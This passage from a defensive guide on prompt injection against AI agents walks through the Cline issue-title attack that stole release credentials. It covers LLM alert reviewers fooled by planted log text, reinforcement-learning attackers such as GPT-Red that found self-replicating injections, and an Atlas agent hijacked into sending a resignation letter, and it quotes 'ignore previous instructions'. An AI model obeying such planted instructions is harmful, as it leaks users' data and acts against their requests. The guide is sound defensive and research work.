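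| Step | Record that existed | Record that could have existed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker files the issue | The public issue, which survives only in an archive | Validation record for the title |
| Agent installs the package | Job log, probably without full tool calls | Trace with the command, and a runtime alert |
| Attacker's code replaces the cache | GitHub's cache entries | Alert on more than 10 GB of new cache data |
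| Release job exposes the credentials | Failed jobs with an empty clean-up step | Alert on a connection to an unfamiliar address |
| Attacker publishes 2.3.0 | npm's record of the publishing account | Alert to Cline's staff about an unusual release |

An input check might have missed the issue title, because people often mention packages and installation errors when they report software problems. The install command would have been better evidence, but a rule that allowed packages only from Cline's own repository would have let it through. GitHub can serve code from someone's copy of a project under the original project's address, so the command appeared to install something from Cline. A monitor that compared the command with the agent's task could have caught it much more easily, since an agent that sorts issues has little reason to install anything.

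Khan's report of 1 January, 27 days before the attack, was in effect a test finding. It identified the entry point, the tools and the route to the release credentials. If Cline's staff had recorded it as an open finding, a runtime alert about an install command would have matched it. Under the decision table in the section on joining the records, an alert that matches an open finding justifies treating the session as active exploitation, even when no guardrail has flagged the input.

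The failed release jobs are a more realistic test of the method because those records did exist. Release jobs fail for many ordinary reasons, so the failures alone might have deserved only a look the next working day. But Khan's report described how an attacker could get from an issue title to that job, and staff who knew this should have treated the failures as urgent. They could have used the failure times to search recent issues for anything resembling the reported attack.

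This depends on someone reading the report. Khan tried to report the weakness through Cline's private reporting channel, by email and in a direct message to its chief executive, but it stayed open for 39 days. Removing the agent in early January would have been far better than ranking its alerts well.

By 17 February the evidence was much stronger. StepSecurity flagged the new release 14 minutes after it appeared, because a user account had published it by hand and it contained a new installation script. The release also lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Likhith says earlier releases had this record, but Cline implies that only releases from version 2.4.0 onward had it, so its absence may have been less unusual than StepSecurity thought. Even so, an unusual release a week after someone claimed to hold working credentials should have had top priority.

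The release stayed available for about eight hours, and Likhith reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages. Cline says OpenClaw posed no security risk, but Likhith points out that it runs continuously with broad access to the machine. The attacker seems to have chosen a fairly mild payload and could have used the same token to publish a much worse one.

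### Confirming and containing an attack

When the combined evidence points to active exploitation, staff should suspend the affected tool and preserve the trace at about the same time. Waiting for certainty gives the attacker more time, and cleaning up in a hurry can destroy the evidence.

Staff should **suspend the tool** as well as block the sender, because the attacker can open another account. Cline removed the issue-sorting agent entirely. Khan had suggested a narrower change that would have let it read files but not run commands or edit anything. Staff could withdraw the email agent's send tool but still let it summarise messages. They should also stop other systems from using anything the hijacked agent may have altered. Cline stopped its release jobs from loading the shared cache, and an email agent's operator would need to isolate any notes the agent had saved.

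The attacker changed the issue's title to "user error", and the issue later disappeared. Bargury recovered the original only because an independent archive had copied it. A private mailbox has no such archive, so staff should export the original email, the prompt, the tool calls and their results, the guardrail records and the version details before anyone deletes the message.

**Verifying the effect in the target system**

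Cline's staff compared its npm packages, file by file, with the source code, and traced every editor-extension release to an authorised job. They found that the main program in 2.3.0 was identical to the previous version and that only a settings file had changed. For the email agent, the equivalent check uses the mail server's record of the recipient and attachment.

An audit like this can show that an attacker has not done something, but not that they no longer can. On 11 February Cline told Khan, correctly as far as anyone knows, that nobody had published an unauthorised release. But the exposed token still worked, and someone used it six days later.

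**Credentials should be revoked and then tested.** After deleting the wrong token, Cline's staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token didn't appear there. Cline now checks the credential itself instead of relying on a dashboard. An email agent's operator could make a harmless request with the old token and confirm that the server refuses it. The list of credentials to revoke should include those in any system the attacker could have reached through the agent, since Cline lost credentials that belonged to a different job.

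**Staff can search past logs for both the content and the action.** A search for the planted title would find close copies but miss the same account's earlier attack on New Relic, which hid a command in the name of a code branch. Both attacks made a machine download a script and run it immediately, so a search for that action would have a good chance of finding both. For the email agent, staff could search for the content hash and then for the same pattern of tool calls.

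The search should start from the date the weakness appeared rather than the date of the first alert. Cline searched back to 21 December, the day it introduced the agent. Changes to guardrail rules can wait until the search has shown which actions the attack involved.

### Language models as alert reviewers

Few security teams have time to investigate every alert this thoroughly, so having a language model do the first review is appealing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well that works. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles an organisation's alerts.) Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, gives a model one alert and access to a working SIEM. The model chooses what to search for, then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

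Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising the model's work, all with GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a simulated company. Of these alerts, 225 were related to the attack. The simplest method, in which the model made up to three searches and gave an answer, did best and missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. More elaborate methods used several times as much computation and did worse. The worst method missed 70.2%.

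Many errors followed searches that found nothing. When one method, ReAct, retrieved no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. A search may find nothing because the model looked for the wrong host or time. Cline's staff made a similar mistake when they took an empty list of tokens as proof that no token was active.

Asking the model to review its own answer made its decisions worse overall. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The methods also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again.

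Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these problems. One agent plans the investigation and commits to a proposed decision, while another runs the searches. A third challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A fourth acts as judge and can order another round of searches if important evidence is missing. The judge dismisses an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was sufficiently complete.

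AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. That is a reasonable workload for this test, because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks. Based on the published scores, AIDA escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. If only one alert in 1,000 were related to an attack, about 8% of the escalated alerts would be attack-related at the same error rates.

AIDA may do worse on other alerts, partly because its designers based it on failures they had seen on these same ones. The sample was also unusually easy to sort by detection rule. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. The reviewing models weren't told this, so the comparison between methods is still informative. But an alert about an email agent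 sending a document can easily be harmless or malicious, and AIDA's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle such alerts.

The dataset also contains ordinary network attacks, mainly website scans. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer models may well do better with the simpler methods. An operator can still adopt two of AIDA's rules with any model: a search that finds nothing should not count as evidence of safety, and a separate reviewer should check each dismissal.

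### Hostile text in the reviewer's evidence

Like a runtime monitor, a model that reviews alerts has to read text that attackers may have written, such as a browser's user-agent string or the username from a failed login. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested planted log text on GPT-4o-mini. It influenced the model 26.6% of the time on average across the attacks and tasks they tested, and 11.8% of the time with the strongest defence. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) also found that plausible cover stories in fields an attacker can write to could mislead an automated reviewer.

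The risk is greater for prompt injection alerts, because the evidence is likely to include text written to control a model. If the validation record for the email agent contains the planted instruction, the reviewer will read it too. AIDA's separate roles may not prevent this, since the agents that propose, challenge and judge a decision all use the same retrieved evidence.

*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes several safeguards against injection. Before an alert reaches the model, the SIEM limits the length of the text, moves anything that matches a known injection pattern into a separate field, and removes the instruction. The model then checks the alert for other signs of injection. A final check allows only four responses: block an address, delete a file, stop a process or do nothing. The system reports the injections it catches to the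 SIEM, so human analysts can see that someone tried to influence the model.

The list of permitted responses prevents the model from running arbitrary commands, but an attacker might still benefit from a permitted response such as "do nothing" or "delete a file". The model also has to judge its own input and output. The ALERT-BENCH results are a reason not to rely heavily on this self-review, although they concerned ordinary alerts.

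For agent incidents, it would probably be safer to keep the original text in an evidence store and give the reviewing model only facts extracted by ordinary software. These could include the source of the content, the guardrail's score, the tools the agent called, and whether the recipient's address appeared in the user's request. An attacker can still choose some of those values, such as a file name, so the software should limit their length and label them as untrusted. If the decision requires the full text, the alert should go to a person.

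The reviewer's permissions matter at least as much as its input. Cline's issue-sorting agent was also a model that reviewed text from strangers, and the attack was possible because it could run commands. A reviewer that can only read logs and recommend a priority can't be used to steal credentials in the same way. It could still recommend dismissing a real alert, so staff should regularly read a random sample of the alerts it recommended dismissing, and shouldn't dismiss an alert on its recommendation if the alert matches an open test finding.

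## Turning observed attacks into guardrail rules

Suspending the email agent's send tool stops the leak, but the employee needs that tool. Before staff switch it back on, they have to make a change that blocks the same attack and others like it. A rushed change could block the accountant as well, or stop only the exact message that the first attacker sent.

### The update cycle

1. Confirm that the attack was real, and what it made the agent do.
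2. Isolate the part that made it work.
3. Produce variants, along with harmless text that looks similar.
4. Choose where to make the fix.
5. Test the fix against past attacks and ordinary traffic.
6. Run it without blocking, and read what it flags.
7. Release it to a growing share of sessions.
8. Review it on a fixed date, and retire it if it no longer helps.

The trace, the mail server's record and a replay are usually enough to complete the first step. Failed attacks can go through the cycle too, but false alarms shouldn't.

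For the second step, staff can remove one part of the email at a time and replay the rest. Suppose the outsider's email contains a claim that the employee has already approved the transfer, an instruction to forward the tax document, and formatting that hides both. The complete email hijacked the copy of the agent in 12 of 50 runs. If it still works 11 times without the hidden formatting but only twice without the claim of approval, the attack depends mostly on the claim. A rule against hidden text would stop this email, but the attacker could make the same claim in visible text.

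The variants should differ in more than wording. For the email agent, they could include other languages, attachments, calendar invitations and other excuses for sending a document. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor automates this step for a guardrail on chat traffic. Staff supply at least 30 examples of a new technique, and a language model turns them into rewriting rules. The system then applies these rules to both harmless and harmful requests, so the guardrail learns that an unusual style is not in itself an attack. The email agent's harmless set should include the accountant's "please send me the tax document".

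### Comparing the fixes

| Fix | Time to release | What it stops | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Minutes | Identical copies | Almost none |
| Text pattern | Hours | Wording that someone has listed | Few or many, depending on how common the words are |
| Classifier examples | About a day | Similar attacks, including some new wording | Hard to predict without testing |
| Tool-permission rule | Hours | Any wording that needs the forbidden action | Ordinary tasks that need the same action |
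| Retraining the agent | Probably weeks | Many related attacks | The agent may abandon ordinary tasks |

Most of these times are rough estimates. The classifier figure comes from Ming and colleagues, whose system took 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of staff time. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours, and an operator without such a system will probably take closer to that.

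The fixes work well in sequence. Staff can block the known email by its hash within minutes, limit the send tool the same day, and add examples to the classifier later. Retraining the model is usually up to its developer, so an operator using a commercial model can only report the attack and wait for that fix.

Text patterns are quick to write but often miss attacks. In Gazani and colleagues' test of 20 injections hidden in security alerts, fixed patterns caught 3 and language-model checks caught 18. The team proposes adding the phrasing of the missed attacks to the guardrail, which should help with those attacks but may not with rewritten ones.

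Rules on the agent's actions can also be too narrow. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) built HARD, a system that analyses failed sessions and selects whether to change the written security policy in the agent's context or the fixed rules on its actions. The table shows results on attacks kept out of the update process.

| Defence | Indirect injections that succeeded | User tasks completed under those attacks | Attacks through poisoned memory that succeeded |
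|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 24.2% | 63.9% |
| Action rules | 19.2% | 24.0% | 30.8% |
| Written policy | 1.3% | 6.7% | 32.7% |
| Both | 1.3% | 17.8% | 13.9% |

The action rules barely affected indirect injection, but they halved the success rate of attacks through memory. Ruan and colleagues suggest that such rules tend to capture surface patterns. The written policy stopped nearly all the indirect injections, but the agent completed far fewer of the users' tasks. (The paper's text disagrees with its table on several results, and gives 6.7% instead of 13.9% for this last result.) An action rule is therefore likely to work well only if it restricts something the attacker can't do without.

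### Blocking the wording or limiting the recipients

In the email agent's case, the attacker needs an outside recipient. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this kind of reasoning as source-sink analysis. An attack needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, such as an email, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party.

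OpenAI's example of a source is a polite email about restructuring a company, which tells the reader's assistant that it is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one user request. OpenAI says input classifiers don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because recognising one is much like recognising a lie without knowing the context.

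Suppose staff consider two rules for the email agent. The first blocks any message containing the phrase "forward the latest tax document". The second lets the agent send mail outside the firm only to addresses that the employee typed in the current session or confirmed on screen.

| Attacker's next attempt | Text pattern | Limit on outside recipients |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence from a new account | Stops it | Stops it |
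| "Send our archive the newest tax file" | Misses it | Stops it |
| The same request in French | Misses it | Stops it |
| An instruction split across five emails | Misses it | Stops it |
| An instruction to put the figures in a web address and open it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the rule covers web requests |
| An instruction to leave a deadline email out of the summary | Misses it | Misses it |

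The recipient limit works because every version of the attack that emails the document to a stranger has to list the stranger as a recipient. Data can still leave in other ways, so staff should list all the tools that can send it, including shared links and automatic forwarding. OpenAI applies a similar check, called Safe Url, to web addresses. When information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, the system either shows it to the user for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

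The limit also needs careful wording. If it allowed any address the firm had dealt with before, an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would get past it. An employee who is asked for confirmation twenty times a day may stop reading the question, so the agent should ask only about new recipients and show the attachment's name alongside the address.

### Testing the rule and counting its cost

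A rule that looks right may still fail to load or never trigger. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), which generates rules for a network intrusion detector, runs each rule on recorded malware traffic and on harmless traffic. Its main score was 0.539 when it used the results to repair the rules, up from 0.456 when it checked only their syntax. An operator can test guardrail rules in the same way by replaying stored attacks against a copy of the agent, as in the test that showed which detectors detected each attack.

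Ming and colleagues use a regression test, a check that old functions still work after a change, to decide whether to release a new version of their guardrail. The version must reach an F1 score of at least 95% on the new threat, and its score must not fall by more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90% on the new threat, the system generates new training data. For results in between, it runs another round of training. After a second failure, a person takes over.

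The tests should cover past attacks, ordinary work, and ordinary work with an attack planted in it. When Ruan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write HARD's defences, the success rate of memory attacks fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, and the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks. But when an attack was present, it completed only 7.2% of users' tasks, down from 57.8%. Testing only on clean sessions would have missed this drop, which would have let anyone stop the agent from working by sending it a suspicious email.

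Even a very low false-alarm rate can block many legitimate sessions. Suppose a new rule catches 10 more attacks a day but wrongly blocks 0.05% of one million daily sessions. That is 500 wrong blocks a day, or 50 for each extra attack caught, so only about 2% of the new blocks are correct. If each wrong block wastes five minutes of someone's time, the total is about 42 hours a day, or just over four hours for each extra attack caught.

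Spending four hours to prevent an attack is reasonable if it keeps a tax return private, but probably not if it keeps a newsletter out of a summary. If only two of the 10 attacks would have hijacked the agent, the figure rises to about 21 hours per hijacking prevented.

Staff have better options than accepting or rejecting the rule as it stands. They could have the agent ask for confirmation instead of blocking. If each question takes ten seconds, answering the 500 false alarms would take about 83 minutes a day. Staff could also apply the rule only where the agent has both a send tool and outside content to read. If that describes a tenth of sessions, and the false alarms are evenly spread, the wrong blocks fall to 50 a day, and the rule still catches every attack it caught before that needs the send tool.

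A small test can easily miss a rate this low. If the true rate is 0.05%, a test on 1,000 ordinary sessions has about a 61% chance of showing no wrong blocks. Staff would need about 6,000 sessions without a wrong block to be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than 0.05%.

### Running, releasing and retiring the rule

The next step is to run the rule on live traffic with blocking turned off. The log records which sessions the rule would have blocked, and staff read them. At one million sessions a day, the rule above would produce about 21 false alarms in an hour, enough for staff to see whether they share a cause, such as one supplier's invoices.

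A smaller organisation learns less about attacks this way. With 10,000 sessions a day and the same rates, it would see about five false alarms a day but only one attack every ten days. A week's run would have a roughly even chance of containing no attacks. In that case, the replayed attacks are the only practical evidence that the rule catches anything.

Staff can then let the rule block in 1% of sessions, then 10%, then all of them. At one million sessions a day, the first stage would produce about five wrong blocks a day, few enough to fix by hand. Until the last stage, most sessions run without the new rule, so the hash block and any emergency limit on the send tool should stay in place. Staff also need to be able to undo an update quickly. Ming and colleagues train each new version of their guardrail from the original base model, so they can discard a bad update completely by going back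 to the previous version.

Each rule should have an owner, a review date, and a link to the incident and tests that justify it. For web attacks, *GRIDAI* (2025) first classifies each new sample as needing either a repair to an existing rule or a new rule, which helps limit overlapping rules. More rules are not always safer. HARD's written policy alone let through 4.8% of multi-turn attacks, while the policy and action rules together let through 12.1%.

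A rule that hasn't fired for six months may be useless, or attackers may have given up because of it. Before retiring it, staff should replay the original attack and its variants with the rule switched off. If another defence or a newer model stops them all, staff can remove the rule. The attacks should stay in the regression tests, because a later change to the agent may make them work again.

### The Rapid Response experiment

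*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how much a guardrail can learn from a few jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The study used six jailbreaking strategies, three chat models and a separate classifier that checked each prompt before the chat model answered.

Their main technique was "proliferation". After seeing a successful jailbreak, a language model summarised the strategy and wrote up to 1,000 variants with different harmful goals. Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using these variants:

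- writing text patterns
- fine-tuning the classifier
- training a simpler classifier on embeddings
- showing the classifier the five most similar examples
- adding a defensive instruction to the user's prompt

Fine-tuning worked best, cutting the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same form after one example of each strategy. It cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 on variants it had not seen, such as a request in Morse code when the examples used other codes. Text patterns also cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 on attacks of the same form, but they did much worse on unseen variants. All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though fine-tuning increased these refusals the least.

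After fine-tuning, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was about 12% with no variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. Adding variants helped the text patterns much less, roughly halving the attack success rate.

These results are encouraging for the classifier fix, but they come from chats in which the attacker was the user. Peng and colleagues also assumed that someone could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the hard problem for agents and the reason for combining the three records. They warn that responding quickly may not be enough if a single failure does serious harm. For example, an email agent could do serious harm by sending the wrong document once.

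Later systems apply the idea continuously. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike its training data and updates itself on them. It adapted more slowly to attacks written in Zulu or in Base64, a way of encoding text. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats, its detector never flagged two of them because the text looked ordinary. It would probably also miss a planted instruction that reads like normal office mail.

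Ming and colleagues' system has been part of Sangfor's production process since April 2026. In two months it closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, so this weakness seems to be common. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, and none of its published tests involves an agent using tools.

### Three ways an update can go wrong

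**A rule can fit one example too closely.** *AIR* (2026) had GPT-5 write incident-response rules for agents. The rules worked well overall, but some were tied to specific examples and others were too abstract to be useful, so the paper recommends that people check and correct them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares prompts with a store of known attacks. Replacing words with synonyms helped attacks evade this comparison, but the guardrail's other checks kept its overall detection rate high.

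Collecting more attack examples doesn't necessarily produce a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then attacked both versions with three methods they had not seen. In the worst case, the version trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

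The likely reason is that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, it tends to reuse it. The tools check for variety by measuring differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters. The remedy is to sort attacks by technique and look for missing techniques. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) also measures attack tools by the range of techniques they cover from a fixed list.

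**Hostile samples enter the training data.** An attacker who knows that the operator trains a classifier on flagged emails can send some designed to mistrain it. Fifty fake attacks that imitate a supplier's invoices could train the classifier to block the real supplier. Strange but harmless emails could train it to treat a certain phrase as safe, which the attacker could then use in a later attack.

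Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each new threat before training starts, partly to make the system hard to poison. Their system also refers a group of unusual conversations to staff only if the group contains at least 30. This filters out noise, but an attacker can reach the threshold by sending 30 emails. Staff should therefore limit how many samples can come from one sender or campaign, record where each sample came from, and test every update on a fixed set that outsiders can't influence. If a language model writes the rules, it will also read the attacker's text, so it should not be able to release the rules itself.

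**The tests reuse the attacks that produced the rule.** A pattern written from five emails will catch those five, so testing it on them doesn't show whether it will catch other attacks. A random split doesn't help much if the test set contains near copies of the emails used to write the rule. Zavrak's detectors, for example, did much better when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. Staff should hold back whole incidents or techniques for testing, and ask testers who haven't seen the rule to write new attacks.

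Ming and colleagues kept their seed examples out of the test sets, and also tested their guardrail on published attacks it had not trained on. It scored between 92% and 97% on three sets of these. Even a good held-back set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because staff who adjust a rule after each failed test gradually fit it to the test. They should add new attacks regularly and use some of them only once, for the final decision.

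### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser agent

In December 2025, OpenAI described a loop of this kind for the agent in its Atlas browser. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success over many attempts, to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a planted instruction, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the instruction and retry several times before choosing a final version. Access to the agent's private reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see it.

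OpenAI describes an attack in which an email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, sent the resignation, and never wrote the reply. OpenAI says other attacks led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

When the attacker finds a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it. OpenAI also uses the attack traces to change its monitoring, the model's safety instructions and other safeguards. It can use the same process for techniques it copies from outside attackers. By the time of the announcement, all Atlas users had a newly trained agent.

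OpenAI's account doesn't include success rates before and after the update, the number of attacks found, the time from discovery to release, or the effect on ordinary tasks. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. OpenAI did show one example of the updated agent detecting an injection and warning the user.

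OpenAI later published figures for its models, but not for Atlas. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger automated attacker trained against a varied set of defending models. On a copy of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested for unnecessary refusals and found the model's normal capabilities unaffected.

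OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used environments kept out of training, but GPT-Red also wrote attacks used to train the model, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle attackers who use different methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded.

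OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is an October safety report on two newer models. A Chinese news article by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect injections and 99.99% on a test of following the right instructions when they conflict. These are large improvements and good evidence that repeated attack and retraining works. But a failure rate of roughly 3% is still high if an attacker can send hundreds of emails.

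Limits on actions are therefore still worth having. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found instructions that made simulated agents copy the instructions into their own emails and files, which could spread them to other agents. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist such instructions, and outside commentators also recommend restricting which agents can write files or send data out. The email agent's recipient limit would stop such a message from reaching strangers, but the message could still spread inside the firm.

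### Test-and-repair rounds with the UK AI Security Institute

Human testers can work in a similar loop. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes rounds of testing with the UK AI Security Institute that began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. The institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

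The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded with engineering changes, policy enforcement changes, or extra classifier training. Some of the problems were configuration errors that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. More classifier training would not have fixed those, which is a good reason to decide where a fix belongs before starting work on it.

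The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, switch off individual protections and work without risking a ban. Operators could copy this by showing their own testers each guardrail's verdict. By the end, attacks that got past the whole system needed sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been caught and banned before succeeding. OpenAI gives no success rates for the start and end of the process.

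These rounds concerned safeguards against biological misuse, not agent hijacking. In a separate test that did involve hijacking, CAISI, the US centre, found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijack and took over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

### Sharing attack patterns

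An operator that has confirmed an attack can help others stop it. The sender's address and the content hash are the simplest things to share. Other organisations can search for them immediately, but the attacker can easily change them. A description of the technique stays useful longer, especially if it includes the entry point, the tools and the expected trace. The most useful package would also include test cases, because another operator's agent may have different tools and need a different fix. Peng and colleagues published their benchmark as open source, and Ming and colleagues released nine test sets covering their six threats.

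MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives organisations a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems by numbering each technique. In Gazani and colleagues' scheme, the attack on the email agent would involve AML.T0051 (prompt injection), AML.T0053 (misuse of the agent's tools) and AML.T0057 (leaking data). Their system labels alerts with ATLAS techniques, so analysts can count how often each one appears and see which have no tests.

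ATLAS technique numbers are too broad to serve as guardrail rules. AML.T0051 covers both an obvious "ignore previous instructions" and OpenAI's polite email about restructuring, and a guardrail that stops the first may miss the second. Two analysts may also classify the same attack differently. Gazani and colleagues file an instruction planted in a log under AML.T0051 in one experiment, and similar instructions under AML.T0054 (jailbreaking) in another. A shared report should therefore describe the attack in words as well as by number.

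Publishing a technique helps attackers who haven't thought of it, as Cline's maintainers discovered, so the finder should normally tell the affected developer privately first and agree on a publication date with them. If attackers are already using the technique, other operators need a warning sooner. A short description of the dangerous action may be enough for them to restrict the relevant tool.

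Shared reports can also carry attacks. Gazani and colleagues warn that someone could submit a malicious address to a public threat feed with a description that contains a prompt injection. A SIEM that passes the description to a language model would then deliver the injection to the model. An operator should treat text from a feed as untrusted, and put any rule based on it through the same tests as the operator's own rules.
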